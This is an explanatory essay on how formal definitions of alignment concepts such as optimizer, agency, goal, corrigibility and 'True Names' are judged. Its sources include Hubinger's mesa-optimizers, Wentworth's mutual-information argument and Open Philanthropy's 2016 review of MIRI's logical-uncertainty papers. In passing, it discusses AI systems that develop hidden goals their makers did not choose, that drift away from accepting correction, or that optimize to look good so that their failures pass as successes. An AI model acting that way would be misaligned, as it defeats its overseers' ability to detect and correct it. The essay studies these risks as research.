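# How formal definitions of alignment concepts are judged as research output

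## What a formal definition is meant to capture, and how it is tested

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Most of its published work reports an experiment or proposes a method. A smaller part, much of it called "agent foundations", produces mathematical definitions of what it means for a system to optimize, have a goal, be an agent, or accept correction from its operators. Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI rely heavily on these terms, and the people who define them hope that exact definitions will show which of the arguments hold. Reviewers can't run a definition like an experiment or prove it like a theorem, so they need another way to judge whether it is good.

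The term "optimizer" shows why researchers write formal definitions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues worried that training could produce a neural network that runs its own search for an objective its makers did not choose. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and gave humans as an example. Evolution selected for genes that spread, but it produced brains that pursue other things, and some people decide not to have children.

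Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, answered that humans are clearly not mesa-optimizers by this definition. He argued that most of what people do is habit and heuristic. When a brain does choose, it usually weighs three or four options at most, and there is little reason to think it compares even those against an explicit objective. A commenter disagreed, using the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads library books, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour planning a breakout. A psychologist would group Bob with Carol, but a prison architect should group him with Alice. Five layers of security, each 90% reliable, will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, whereas Alice or Bob will arrange for all five to fail at once.

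Another participant said the two did not really disagree, which seems right as far as the facts about human behaviour go. Barnett wanted "optimizer" to describe how a whole system works, while the commenter wanted it to cover any system whose behaviour comes partly from deliberate search. The choice matters in practice. If dangerous networks must contain an explicit objective, engineers can hope to find and read it; otherwise, they may be looking for something that isn't there. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* drew another distinction. In selection, a process can try many candidates and keep the best, as a training algorithm does. In control, a system has only one path through the world and must steer along it, as a thermostat, a plant or a heat-seeking missile does. The 2019 definition covers selection but not control. Demski doubted that choice, because a controller with no search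 inside it might still be powerful and badly misaligned.

### Definitions, theorems and claims about the world

The *target concept* is the informal idea behind a word like "optimizer". A *formal definition* is a mathematical condition or quantity proposed as a precise version of that idea.

*Two definitions of 'definition'*, a note on a Cambridge mathematics site, gives a simple example: a positive integer is prime if it has exactly two factors. The number 1 has only one factor, so it is not prime. Mathematicians chose this definition rather than establishing it by observation or proof. The choice is useful because counting 1 as prime would break the theorem that every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way (6 would be 2 × 3, but also 1 × 2 × 3). Anyone who accepts the definition can check the proof of the theorem that there are infinitely many primes,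 and a critic could challenge it by finding a gap. The claim that certain American cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years rests on observation, so a critic could challenge it by finding cicadas that emerge early. A critic of a definition can only argue that it is a bad one, because it picks out the wrong things or something nobody has a use for.

Alignment papers often define a concept, such as a goal, then present a theorem about systems that satisfy the definition, and then suggest that real AI systems satisfy it. Even a flawless proof of the theorem doesn't support the definition or the suggestion about real systems.

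### Explication

In the 1940s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known description of this kind of work, which he called *explication*. It means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can be used in its place. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) quotes the four criteria for explication from Carnap's 1950 book on probability.

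- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Carnap kept this weak and allowed considerable differences.
- *Exactness*: the rules for using the new concept are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- *Fruitfulness*: the new concept helps people state many general laws or prove many theorems.
- *Simplicity*: among candidates that do equally well on the rest, the simplest wins.

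Carnap wanted the explicator to clarify the old concept informally before formalizing it, a step that authors often skip. This means giving examples of uses the definition should cover and uses it should leave out.

Carnap's work on the word "confirms" shows what the method can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carl Hempel noticed in 1945 that a few seemingly obvious claims about evidence lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. In one version, a wet street seems to confirm "the street is wet and the moon is made of cheese", because it makes half of that sentence true. Whatever confirms a conjunction also seems to confirm its parts, so a wet street would confirm that the moon is made of cheese.

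Carnap fixed this by replacing the ordinary word "confirms" with two definitions. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H *absolutely* if the probability of H given E, P(H | E), is above some fixed threshold, and *incrementally* if P(H | E) is greater than H's prior probability, P(H). The first step of the cheese argument is sound for incremental confirmation, because the wet street does raise the probability of the conjunction. The second step is sound only for absolute confirmation, because each part of a probable conjunction is at least as probable as the whole. No single meaning makes both steps sound. The dispute over "optimizer" is similar, except that there two people each used a different meaning.

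### Three tests

Carnap's criteria give reviewers three tests they can apply. Similarity becomes *fit*, meaning how well a definition agrees with informed judgement on clear cases. Fruitfulness becomes *later use*, meaning the theorems, measurements, designs or further definitions that other people build on the definition. Exactness makes a third test possible because an exact condition has consequences for every case, including cases its author never imagined. Critics can therefore search for a *counterexample*, a case that the definition includes but informed judgement would exclude, or the reverse. Simplicity is left out because it only breaks ties.

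Fit and counterexamples both test a definition against particular cases. The cases for fit are the examples everyone had in mind beforehand, while counterexamples come from someone who has read the formula and is trying to break it.

A digital twin is, roughly, a software model that stays linked to a real machine or process. In *Criteria for Technical Definitions*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer criticizes an industry consortium's official definition of the term, which fails in two ways. The definition includes a long list of virtues, among them the use of both historical and real-time data. Read as a requirement, the list makes the definition a poor fit because it excludes a twin that uses only real-time data, which is plainly a digital twin, if an imperfect one. The opening sentence, taken by itself, requires a data-driven virtual representation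 of real things that is synchronized with them at a stated frequency. Meyer's counterexample is a book about the US political system with a new edition every ten years, which meets this description but is not a digital twin.

A definition can match ordinary usage and still fail because it isn't useful in later work. The old everyday concept of "fish", roughly an animal that lives and swims in water, fitted common speech well and included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded whales because this let them state more general laws. Mathematicians routinely judge definitions by their usefulness too. *The art of definition* (2013), written by a mathematician, says that a good definition leads to better theorems than a bad one, and that algebraic geometry makes no sense without its basic objects.

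A definition can still be useful when it has a counterexample. The standard first-order axioms for arithmetic are true of the counting numbers, but they are also true of structures with extra elements larger than every counting number. Dutilh Novaes and Reck call this overgeneration, meaning that the definition lets in too much, but they allow that the axioms may still be adequate for some purposes. Other reviewers are stricter. The alignment researcher John Wentworth wants a definition to hold up under *optimization pressure*, a search for extreme values of a quantity that exposes any gap between the quantity and the idea it stands for.

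### Trivialization

Definitions of goals and agency often fail in the same way, and explaining this failure requires three terms. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A simple thermostat's policy is to switch the heater on, with probability 1, whenever the room is below 19 degrees. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A *causal model* is a set of variables, with arrows and rules for how each depends on the others, that can be used to work out what an intervention would change. For example, holding the heater off by hand would make the room colder but would not change the weather outside.

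Now suppose someone proposes that a system has a goal if there is some utility function that its behaviour maximizes. Take a brick, and call its actual behaviour *b*. Let the utility function *u* be

u(x) = 1 if x = b, and u(x) = 0 otherwise.

The brick maximizes *u* perfectly in every situation by being a brick. This is an example of *trivialization*, in which a choice left open by the definition makes the definition apply to almost any system. Hubinger and colleagues raised the point about bricks and bottle caps themselves, and observed that knowing that such an object "optimizes" this kind of objective is neither interesting nor useful.

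One obvious repair is to restrict the choice, for instance to simple utility functions or to a list fixed in advance, but then someone has to defend the restriction. Another is to require a particular mechanism inside the system, as the 2019 definition does with search, but that excludes Demski's plants and missiles. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that no repair removes the choice entirely for agency, because whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on a reference frame that someone has to pick. The argument is supposed to hold whatever the exact wording of "agency". If that is right, the useful question about a definition of agency is what limits the choice of frame, and whether there is any reason for that limit besides excluding the thermostat.

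### When the intuitions are the problem

The fit test uses informed judgement as evidence. But people want a definition because their judgements are muddled, and they may be muddled even about the cases they feel sure of.

In 1963 Peter Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one is "to change the subject" and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many such problems, and the intuitions behind them, come from the imprecision of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears in a better language was never a real one. Both have a point, but neither position helps a reviewer decide what to do with a particular intuition. Dutilh Novaes and Reck add a difficulty that care cannot remove. A formalization has to resemble the old idea closely enough to be about the same thing, yet we learn something from it only where it departs from that idea. They also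 describe how the dispute can stall. In 1990 John Etchemendy argued that Alfred Tarski's definition of logical consequence misses the "intuitive notion", but he didn't say what that notion was, and this hurt the debate that followed.

Some concepts used in alignment research have no agreed definition. The wiki page *Defining optimization* notes that optimizing systems have no accepted formal definition, though people tend to feel they know one when they see it. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the word "agent" through decades of computer science and finds no consensus on its meaning, even in the early years.

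In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021), the alignment researcher Adam Shimi takes up "deconfusion", a term from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Shimi adds that people always do this with an application in mind, even if the application is only curiosity. The aim is to find the version of the intuition that helps with that application, which doesn't require finding the concept's essence. On this view, the quarrel about Bob in his cell is easy to settle. He belongs with Alice for prison security and with Carol for psychology, and a definition of "escaper" is incomplete if it leaves out its purpose.

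Shimi would judge the resulting definition by its accuracy (whether it fits the initial intuitions) and its usefulness (whether it helps the application). Intuitions therefore count, but they can't rule out a definition on their own. He also says that the presence of mathematics proves little, because anyone with some practice can produce a formal definition. The hard part is arguing that the definition captures the concept and that the same argument wouldn't lead equally well to any other formal object.

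Shimi has also warned about a mistake that people with a background in mathematics, like him, are prone to make. Uncomfortable with an unclear discussion, the researcher rushes to write down an ad hoc formula, is relieved to be working formally again, and goes on to prove theorems, possibly all correct, about the formula instead of the idea. His example is his own definition of goal-directedness, which he has since withdrawn. He advises researchers to keep looking for cases that break the formula and to keep returning to the application. He also advises against importing mathematicians' taste for elegance and generality, since an elegant formula is inadequate if it omits a crucial detail of the concept.

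### Neither mathematics nor science

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025), who works in the field full time, tries to explain why outsiders find agent foundations research hard to assess. Altair describes mathematics as deriving theorems from axioms that need not match reality, and science as starting from an observed phenomenon and testing theories against new observations. Agent foundations studies a real phenomenon, agents, but its methods are almost exclusively mathematical, and its researchers are still unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair finds it hard to think how an experiment would be relevant. In this account, researchers don't yet understand the information they already have, and at the time of writing there were no powerful agents to experiment on. Altair's model for the field is the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out what computing is in 1936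 without running experiments, and his result guided the development of later machines.

The top-voted comment under the essay argues that experiments are how one learns whether a piece of mathematics corresponds to anything real. For every elegant model that captures a phenomenon, there are countless similar-looking ones that don't, and one cannot tell them apart by proof. The commenter adds that people remember the abstract theories that turned out useful and forget the rest. Theories of agency can already be tested on humans and on AI models that anyone can query cheaply. If a theory explains nothing about either, the commenter asks why anyone should expect it to hold for the first really powerful systems.

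Altair replied that "experiments" had not meant all contact with reality. Altair constantly worries about whether the assumptions behind a conjecture match the world, and plans to apply a theory once it makes strong claims. After more than three years Altair had no such theory yet, and would not be surprised if it took a few more. Another reader defended the method by listing concepts that began as thought experiments or mathematics, including Turing machines and information theory. Two commenters questioned the Turing example. One doubted that Turing had been trying to build better computers at all, and the other recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that the theory was a tool for settling a problem in pure logic.

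Altair's reply is fair for unfinished work, but much weaker for a published definition that comes with claims about real AI systems. Each new generation of AI agents makes it harder to argue that there is nothing to test a definition on. The exchange also suggests that the test of later use should distinguish theorems from measurements. Theorems show that a definition is mathematically productive, which the commenter would grant but consider irrelevant. A measurement on an actual system is much stronger evidence, if the result could have come out differently.

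### Who does the judging

Academic referees can check the proofs in a finished paper, but they tend to expect a familiar kind of contribution. Shimi recalls that reviewers, colleagues and advisers did not know what to do with his doctoral work, which clarified how an existing formalism related to better-known models. His only paper at the field's most prestigious conference was also his only one with the usual kind of contribution.

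Advisers to grantmakers ask whether the work will reduce the danger from AI. No proof can settle that question, and the advisers usually have to answer it before the work has been used much. The critic of Altair's essay raised the same problem rudely, asking why anyone in AI safety should pay for this work if it is a pretty branch of near-mathematics.

Commenters on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the two websites where much of this research first appears, quickly offer counterexamples, and authors often answer them on the same page, but no commenter is obliged to read the proofs. Later authors find the most problems, because they try to build on the definition and discover where it fails.

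## Mutual information as the standard for other definitions

John Wentworth wants definitions of goals, agency and human values that hold up under optimization pressure and are as dependable as the definition of mutual information. Claude Shannon introduced mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

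He makes the case with an invented story. Engineers are building a secure electronic device that gives off a faint radio signal, and they want the signal to carry no information about what happens inside the device. To check this, they need a definition of "no information". They choose zero correlation, but an adversary later manages to read the internal signals.

### What zero correlation misses

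The correlation ρ of two variables X and Y is

ρ = (E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]) / (σ_X σ_Y),

where E means the average and σ the standard deviation, a measure of spread. It is 1 or −1 when the values lie exactly on a sloping straight line. It is 0 when the variables are independent, meaning that learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. The engineers' mistake was to assume the converse, that variables with zero correlation must be independent.

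Suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the radio signal is Y = X². The average of X is 0. The average of XY is also 0, because XY is X³, which equals X for these three values. The correlation is therefore zero, even though X completely determines Y. An eavesdropper who picks up Y can tell whether X is 0.

Mutual information catches this. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit):

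H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

In the example, Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, so H(Y) = 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits. Someone who knows X also knows Y, so H(Y | X) = 0 and the mutual information is about 0.918 bits. The eavesdropper starts with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty about X, and hearing Y cuts this to 0.667 bits on average, which is the same reduction of 0.918 bits.

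An engineer told only to keep the correlation at zero could build this device and pass the inspection. A second rule, that X² must also have zero correlation with Y, would catch it, but then the adversary can look for some other relationship. One of Wentworth's readers pointed out that requiring zero correlation between every function of X and every function of Y is equivalent to requiring zero mutual information. X and Y are then independent, so hearing the radio doesn't change the eavesdropper's probabilities for X. More computing doesn't help the eavesdropper either, because the data processing inequality shows that no calculation performed on Y can raise its mutual information with X.

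### Why this formula

The engineers chose correlation because it has several properties that a measure of information should have. Wentworth notes that countless other formulas, such as the squared correlation of e^X and e^Y, have the same properties. The engineers' reasons therefore didn't favour correlation over these alternatives. The choice of mutual information is not arbitrary in this way, because it is exactly the average number of bits a sender saves in communicating X when the receiver already knows Y.

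Shannon proved a theorem of this kind for entropy. He required a measure of uncertainty to change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and stay the same when a choice is split into two stages. A choice among options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for example, has 1.459 bits of uncertainty. The total is the same if the choice is made by tossing a fair coin (1 bit) and then, half the time, choosing between options with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (half of 0.918 bits). Only the entropy formula meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit.

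For Wentworth, uniqueness is the main reason to expect in advance that a definition will work in cases nobody has considered. If several formulas satisfy the stated intuitions, the intuitions may describe one the author didn't choose. Shannon gave his own uniqueness theorem less weight, calling it "in no way necessary for the present theory" and writing that the real justification of the definitions would lie in their implications, which is the test of later use. Later use is probably the stronger evidence, but a reviewer has to judge a new definition before it has had many implications, and can check uniqueness right away.

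### The argument for "True Names"

Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation that holds up in this way a "True Name". His argument that alignment needs them runs roughly as follows.

1. A plan for aligning AI gives the system a target that stands in for what people want. In the simplest plan, people label outcomes as good or bad and the AI trains on the labels. The labels won't quite match what people want, and the target the AI learns won't quite match the labels.
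2. A powerful system searches hard for whatever scores highest on its target.
3. Such a search breaks stand-ins, or *proxies*. This is Goodhart's law. In a well-known story, planners rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny useless ones, then rewarded it for their total weight and got lumps of steel.
4. Some definitions don't break, and mutual information is one.
5. Researchers should therefore look for definitions of that quality. The candidates include human values, substitutes such as corrigibility (accepting correction), and the concepts of optimizer and goal, which would let researchers inspect a trained network for a goal it shouldn't have.

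The fourth step answers people who think that every measure is an imperfect proxy. One counterexample is enough to refute them, but it doesn't show how often the search for an exact measure succeeds. Wentworth gives a longer list, including force, temperature, electric charge, probability and causality, which were all vague intuitions before someone found the mathematics. The list contains only successes, so it can't show how many vague intuitions were never formalized.

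The fifth step is more doubtful. Competitive markets and the reputations of sellers produced good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. Wentworth raises this example himself and accepts that alignment might also succeed by luck. He answers that people also repeatedly ruined markets and ciphers by accident because they couldn't tell which parts mattered.

Another reader asked how strongly growing capability will push AI systems away from accepting correction. If there is no push, ordinary training is enough. If there is some, better oversight and detection of bad behaviour may be enough, and if it is overwhelming, only True Names will work. This seems to be the crux, because the argument establishes a need for True Names only if the push is very strong, and that depends on facts about AI systems that no definition can supply.

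### Approximation and generalization

One commenter objected that mutual information doesn't meet the standard it is used to set, because nobody can confirm that it is zero. If two unconnected fair coins are flipped three times each, both may come up heads, heads, tails. An estimate from those flips would give 0.918 bits of mutual information, although the true value is zero.

Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalization, and that approximation does little harm. Let *u* be the true utility and *v* a proxy that never differs from it by more than a small amount ε. Let *a* be the option that scores highest on *v*, and *b* the option that is really best. Then

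u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

A system loses at most 2ε, however hard it maximizes the proxy. If the best possible outcome is worth 100 and the proxy is always within 1 of the true value, the result is worth at least 98. The nail factory did much worse because weight tracked usefulness only among ordinary nails, and rewarding weight led the factory to make unusual ones.

The algebra is correct, and it implies that a reviewer should look for cases where the proxy isn't even roughly right. But the bound must hold everywhere, including in situations nobody has examined, and a proxy for human values that met this condition would already be most of a solution. The commenter also objected that a finite sample can't guarantee even an approximate value for mutual information. Wentworth answered that engineers can design for a property they can't measure in general. For example, no program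 can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, yet programmers routinely write software that avoids infinite loops. That answer works for a device whose parts the engineers understand, but it is less reassuring for a trained neural network, which nobody designed part by part.

### Where mutual information itself falls short

Another commenter proposed a device that leaks through both its radio signal and its electricity use. The secret key is one random bit, the electricity use is another, and the radio signal is 1 when the two differ. Neither leak alone has any mutual information with the key, but an adversary who records both can work out the key exactly. The definition handles this case correctly when applied to both leaks together, since together they have one bit of mutual information with the key. Engineers who apply it to one signal at a time would miss the leak.

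Mutual information detects leaks that correlation misses, but it also counts as leaks some information that nobody can exploit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of encryption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they may be useless to anyone else. An engineer who insisted on zero mutual information would have to reject RSA, a standard method of encryption.

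Xu and colleagues repair this by adding the observer to the definition. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens) that any rule in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the same without X. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

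If V contains every possible rule, this quantity is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only straight-line predictions of a single numerical Y, with a fixed bell-shaped error, it is the squared correlation multiplied by the variance of Y. Correlation therefore measures exactly what an eavesdropper can learn by fitting straight lines, and the engineers in the story wrongly assumed that the eavesdropper could do nothing else.

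This makes the contrast between a proxy and a True Name less sharp than Wentworth's story suggests. It also reintroduces a free choice, that of V, and if V is small enough, any device would count as leaking nothing. Engineers can base this choice on the computing power an adversary is likely to have, but definitions of agency rarely offer such a firm, independent basis for their choices.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training method are short and simple, so by Shannon's measure the program learned next to nothing, which is plainly wrong. The paper proposes another measure, epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, leaving out whatever looks random to that observer.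 Mutual information still works as a standard of secrecy against an adversary with unlimited computing power. But the standard example of a True Name is then right for some purposes and wrong for others, much as one would expect from Adam Shimi's account of deconfusion.

### Concepts that may have no True Name

One reader asked what the True Name of a crb or a ghost would be. For some concepts, the question may make no sense. Someone conceded in reply the point about crabs, but argued that most concepts look messy until someone sorts them out, and that much of the work is finding a better, related question. Another reader thought that people trying to define one thing usually end up defining something else, which then deserves its own name.

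These replies are hard to test. If every failure to find a clean definition can count as a sign that people started with the wrong concept, no failure counts against the thesis. Before another reader raised this problem, Wentworth had already said that it would count against the thesis if many clever people with strong incentives looked for a clean definition and didn't find one. He added that this evidence is usually weak because so few people have the necessary skill.

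A definition can also be exact but describe something nobody needs. The reader who asked about crabs gave the example of "tiling agents", a theory of agents that build successors and can rigorously prove things about them. The reader saw no reason to care about that ability. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, describes a similar problem with a definition of entity authentication he had worked on, in which Alice learns that Bob was present a moment ago. Bob may since have left, and nothing Alice has gained helps her keep talking to him. Rogaway found the goal nearly pointless and was surprised by how little this bothered people.

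Another objection is that researchers do useful work without True Names. In a Markov decision process, a standard model in AI, a system moves between states, and its current state and action determine the chances of the next state and the reward. Researchers call this system an "agent" and make progress without having settled what an agent is. The reader who raised this objection asked why alignment should be different. On Wentworth's premises, rough notions are fine while people can see the failures and correct them, but a system that optimizes for looking good produces failures that look like successes. The strength of this answer depends on how well people can detect such failures by other means.

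Wentworth had described a True Name as a sufficiently *precise* formulation. A commenter who mostly agreed objected that precision had little to do with it, since precision in one sense is the opposite of generality. The commenter thought surviving optimization pressure was closer, but it still looked like a consequence of the important property, just as being hard to push is a consequence of inertia and doesn't explain what inertia is. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" and agreed that robustness might be a sufficient condition without being the property itself. The concept of a True Name therefore doesn't yet have a robust formulation of its own, so a reviewer can't use it as a formal criterion.

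The phrase also suggests that the right definition already exists and can be discovered. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, argues instead that people invent definitions. Shannon's theorem gives Wentworth some support, since anyone who accepts its three requirements must arrive at entropy. But someone had to choose those requirements, and Xu and colleagues got a different measure by dropping the assumption of unlimited computing power.

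### Checking a definition before anyone can attack it

No one can yet test a definition of corrigibility by having a vastly superhuman system try to break it. Such a test is unnecessary for mutual information because the proof covers every possible eavesdropper who has access only to Y. A reviewer can look for a similar theorem, one that holds for every system that might search for a flaw, and then check what the theorem assumes the system can access. The device with two leaks shows why the second check matters.

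It also helps to know which way a definition errs. Mutual information produces false alarms, which waste effort, whereas correlation gives false reassurance. For a definition of a dangerous property, such as having a hidden goal, false alarms are usually less harmful. Cryptographers often deliberately choose definitions that err toward false alarms. The standard test of a block cipher (a basic component of encryption) lets the attacker encrypt any text they choose, which few real attackers could do. Rogaway defends the test because real ciphers seem to pass it and designers can build provably secure systems from ciphers that do.

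When independent attempts to define a concept agree, that is further evidence that the definition is right, and it is harder to explain away than a single author's sense that a formula looks right. When Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined the privacy of encrypted messages in 1982, they proved their definition equivalent to others that looked very different. Finzi and colleagues describe similar agreement about what makes an infinite sequence random. One definition requires that the sequence pass every test of randomness that a computer could run, another that no gambler could profit by betting on it, and a third that no program much shorter than the sequence's opening stretch could produce that stretch. All three pick out the same sequences.

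A good definition should also help people find faults in existing designs. In the early 2000s the US National Security Agency released a scheme for keeping messages both private and authentic. Rogaway and another group each broke it in less than a day, and Rogaway credits the recently published definition of that combined goal. Alignment researchers could now test whether a proposed definition similarly helps them find a flaw in a safety method that people had thought sound.

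Rogaway still thinks that definitions are best judged in retrospect, mainly by how many people use them and whether those people say anything interesting. He also warns against expecting too much of a first version. He and Mihir Bellare once published a definition of security for protocols that give two parties a shared secret key. Charles Rackoff soon found an application in which a protocol could satisfy the definition and still be unsafe. The cause was one unnecessary restriction on the order of the attacker's moves, and removing it solved the problem, so the counterexample was not a good reason to discard the definition.

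## Two definitions of reasoning under logical uncertainty, judged by a funder's reviewers

Rogaway judges definitions by what people later do with them, but funders have to decide sooner. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, asked a dozen experts to assess recent work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, and published many of their reviews. The main contribution of one of the papers was a definition of good reasoning about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

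### Probabilities for unproved claims

Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably give it a 10% chance of being a 7. Standard probability theory forbids this, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016). It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact is provable, and in logic a provable statement follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument makes the reasoner certain that it isn't, so the only probabilities allowed are 0 and 1.

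Researchers call this kind of ignorance *logical uncertainty*. More thinking or computing can remove it without new observations of the world. It matters in practice because thinking takes time. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives the example of a program choosing between two methods of sorting a dataset. The program could run both to find out which is faster, but that would defeat the purpose of choosing between them.

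MIRI wanted a reasoner to have two abilities. The first was to notice logical relations between claims before it could settle them. For example, it should give "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" probabilities that add up to at most 1. The second was to notice frequencies, and so assign a probability of about 10% to some distant digit of π being 7. By April 2016 MIRI had a method for each ability but no single method for both.

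### Inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) defined the first ability, which was originally called "uniform coherence", the name the reviewers used. When an early draft appeared in August 2015, Garrabrant (2015) warned readers in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* that the definition might be bad. Garrabrant replaced it nine days later, partly because it tied running time to the code number of a sentence.

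The definition builds on an older idea, *coherence*. An assignment of probabilities P is coherent if every theorem has probability 1, and if P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever φ and ψ provably can't both be true. No program can compute a coherent assignment, because it would have to recognize every theorem. A program can only approach one in stages. M_n(φ) is the probability that a program M gives to the sentence φ at stage n.

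Requiring only that these probabilities become coherent in the limit is too weak, because the program could assign any probabilities to sentences about a long computation until the computation finished, when the probabilities would no longer be useful. The new definition therefore adds conditions on whole sequences of sentences. A sequence is *quickly computable* if some program can write out its nth sentence in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The sentences must be easy to write down, but their proofs can be enormously long.

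M is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions.

1. M_n(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
2. M_n(φ_n) settles on some value whenever the sentences φ_n are quickly computable and each one provably implies the next.
3. M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) tends to 1 whenever all three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, it is provable that exactly one of the three sentences is true (though perhaps not which one).

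Most of the definition's strength comes from the third condition. Let the φ_n be theorems that are easy to write down, and put the contradiction ⊥ in place of both ψ_n and χ_n. Exactly one of the three sentences is then true at each stage, so M_n(φ_n) + 2M_n(⊥) tends to 1. By the first condition, M_n(⊥) tends to 0, so M_n(φ_n) tends to 1. The program therefore learns to assign high confidence to the nth theorem by about stage n, even if a proof would take vastly longer to find.

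Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a program can meet the definition. Their program draws other programs at random, treats their output as claims about mathematics, and keeps any claim it can't yet show to be inconsistent with those it has already accepted.

They themselves said they had no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to assign 10% probability to a 7 in the 10^100th place of π. As far as anyone had shown, a program could satisfy the definition and still fail on this standard example in the field.

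### What the funder asked

MIRI chose five pieces of work from the previous 18 months: a paper on theorem provers that reason about their own proofs, an unfinished draft on "optimal predictors", *Inductive Coherence*, a companion paper on learning frequencies, and an unpublished result on "logical induction". Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires might contribute.

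The funder's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The eight outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two advisers read each of the first four items. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer, reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's wider research agenda.

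Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) reproduces the review forms. Outside reviewers had to comment on a paper's novelty, technical quality and clarity, on how hard it would be for others to get similar results, and on how much it improved understanding of "good reasoning under deductive limitations". Advisers, rather than these reviewers, had to judge its relevance to AI risk. They answered questions about whether the paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI, how far it overcame the obstacle, and whether some other approach looked better.

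Neither form had a question about whether a definition captured its target concept, but the reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* raised the issue, mostly under "significance".

### The objections and the replies

The first outside reviewer asked why these were the right properties. The second condition, for example, concerns sequences of sentences in which each implies the next. "This program halts within n steps" gives such a sequence as n increases, since a program that halts within 10 steps also halts within 11. The reviewer agreed that the probability of a single fixed sentence should settle down, but saw no reason to care about chains of implications. Real decision makers' estimates need not obey such a rule, and it isn't obvious that obeying it would help them decide. Garrabrant and colleagues offer little defence of the condition. They use its general form in only one theorem, which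 says that in an endless series of mutually exclusive claims, the probability of the nth should shrink to 0 as n grows.

This objection bears most directly on the definition, but Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, did not address it in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016). Of that reviewer's comments, he answered only a closing remark that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". He replied that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that established methods don't suit, in the hope that some deep problems are easy but neglected.

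Both outside reviewers complained about the speed of the paper's program, whose running time at stage n is double-exponential in n. If the number of steps were exactly 2^(2^n), stage 5 would take about 4 billion steps, and the number for stage 10 would have 309 digits. Soares answered that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. He said the existing ideal theories of inductive reasoning can't be computed at all, so in that context "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", which is progress. His reply is reasonable because the slowness is a property of one program, and faster programs might also meet the definition. The first reviewer guessed that every program meeting the definition would be about as slow, but neither side had a proof.

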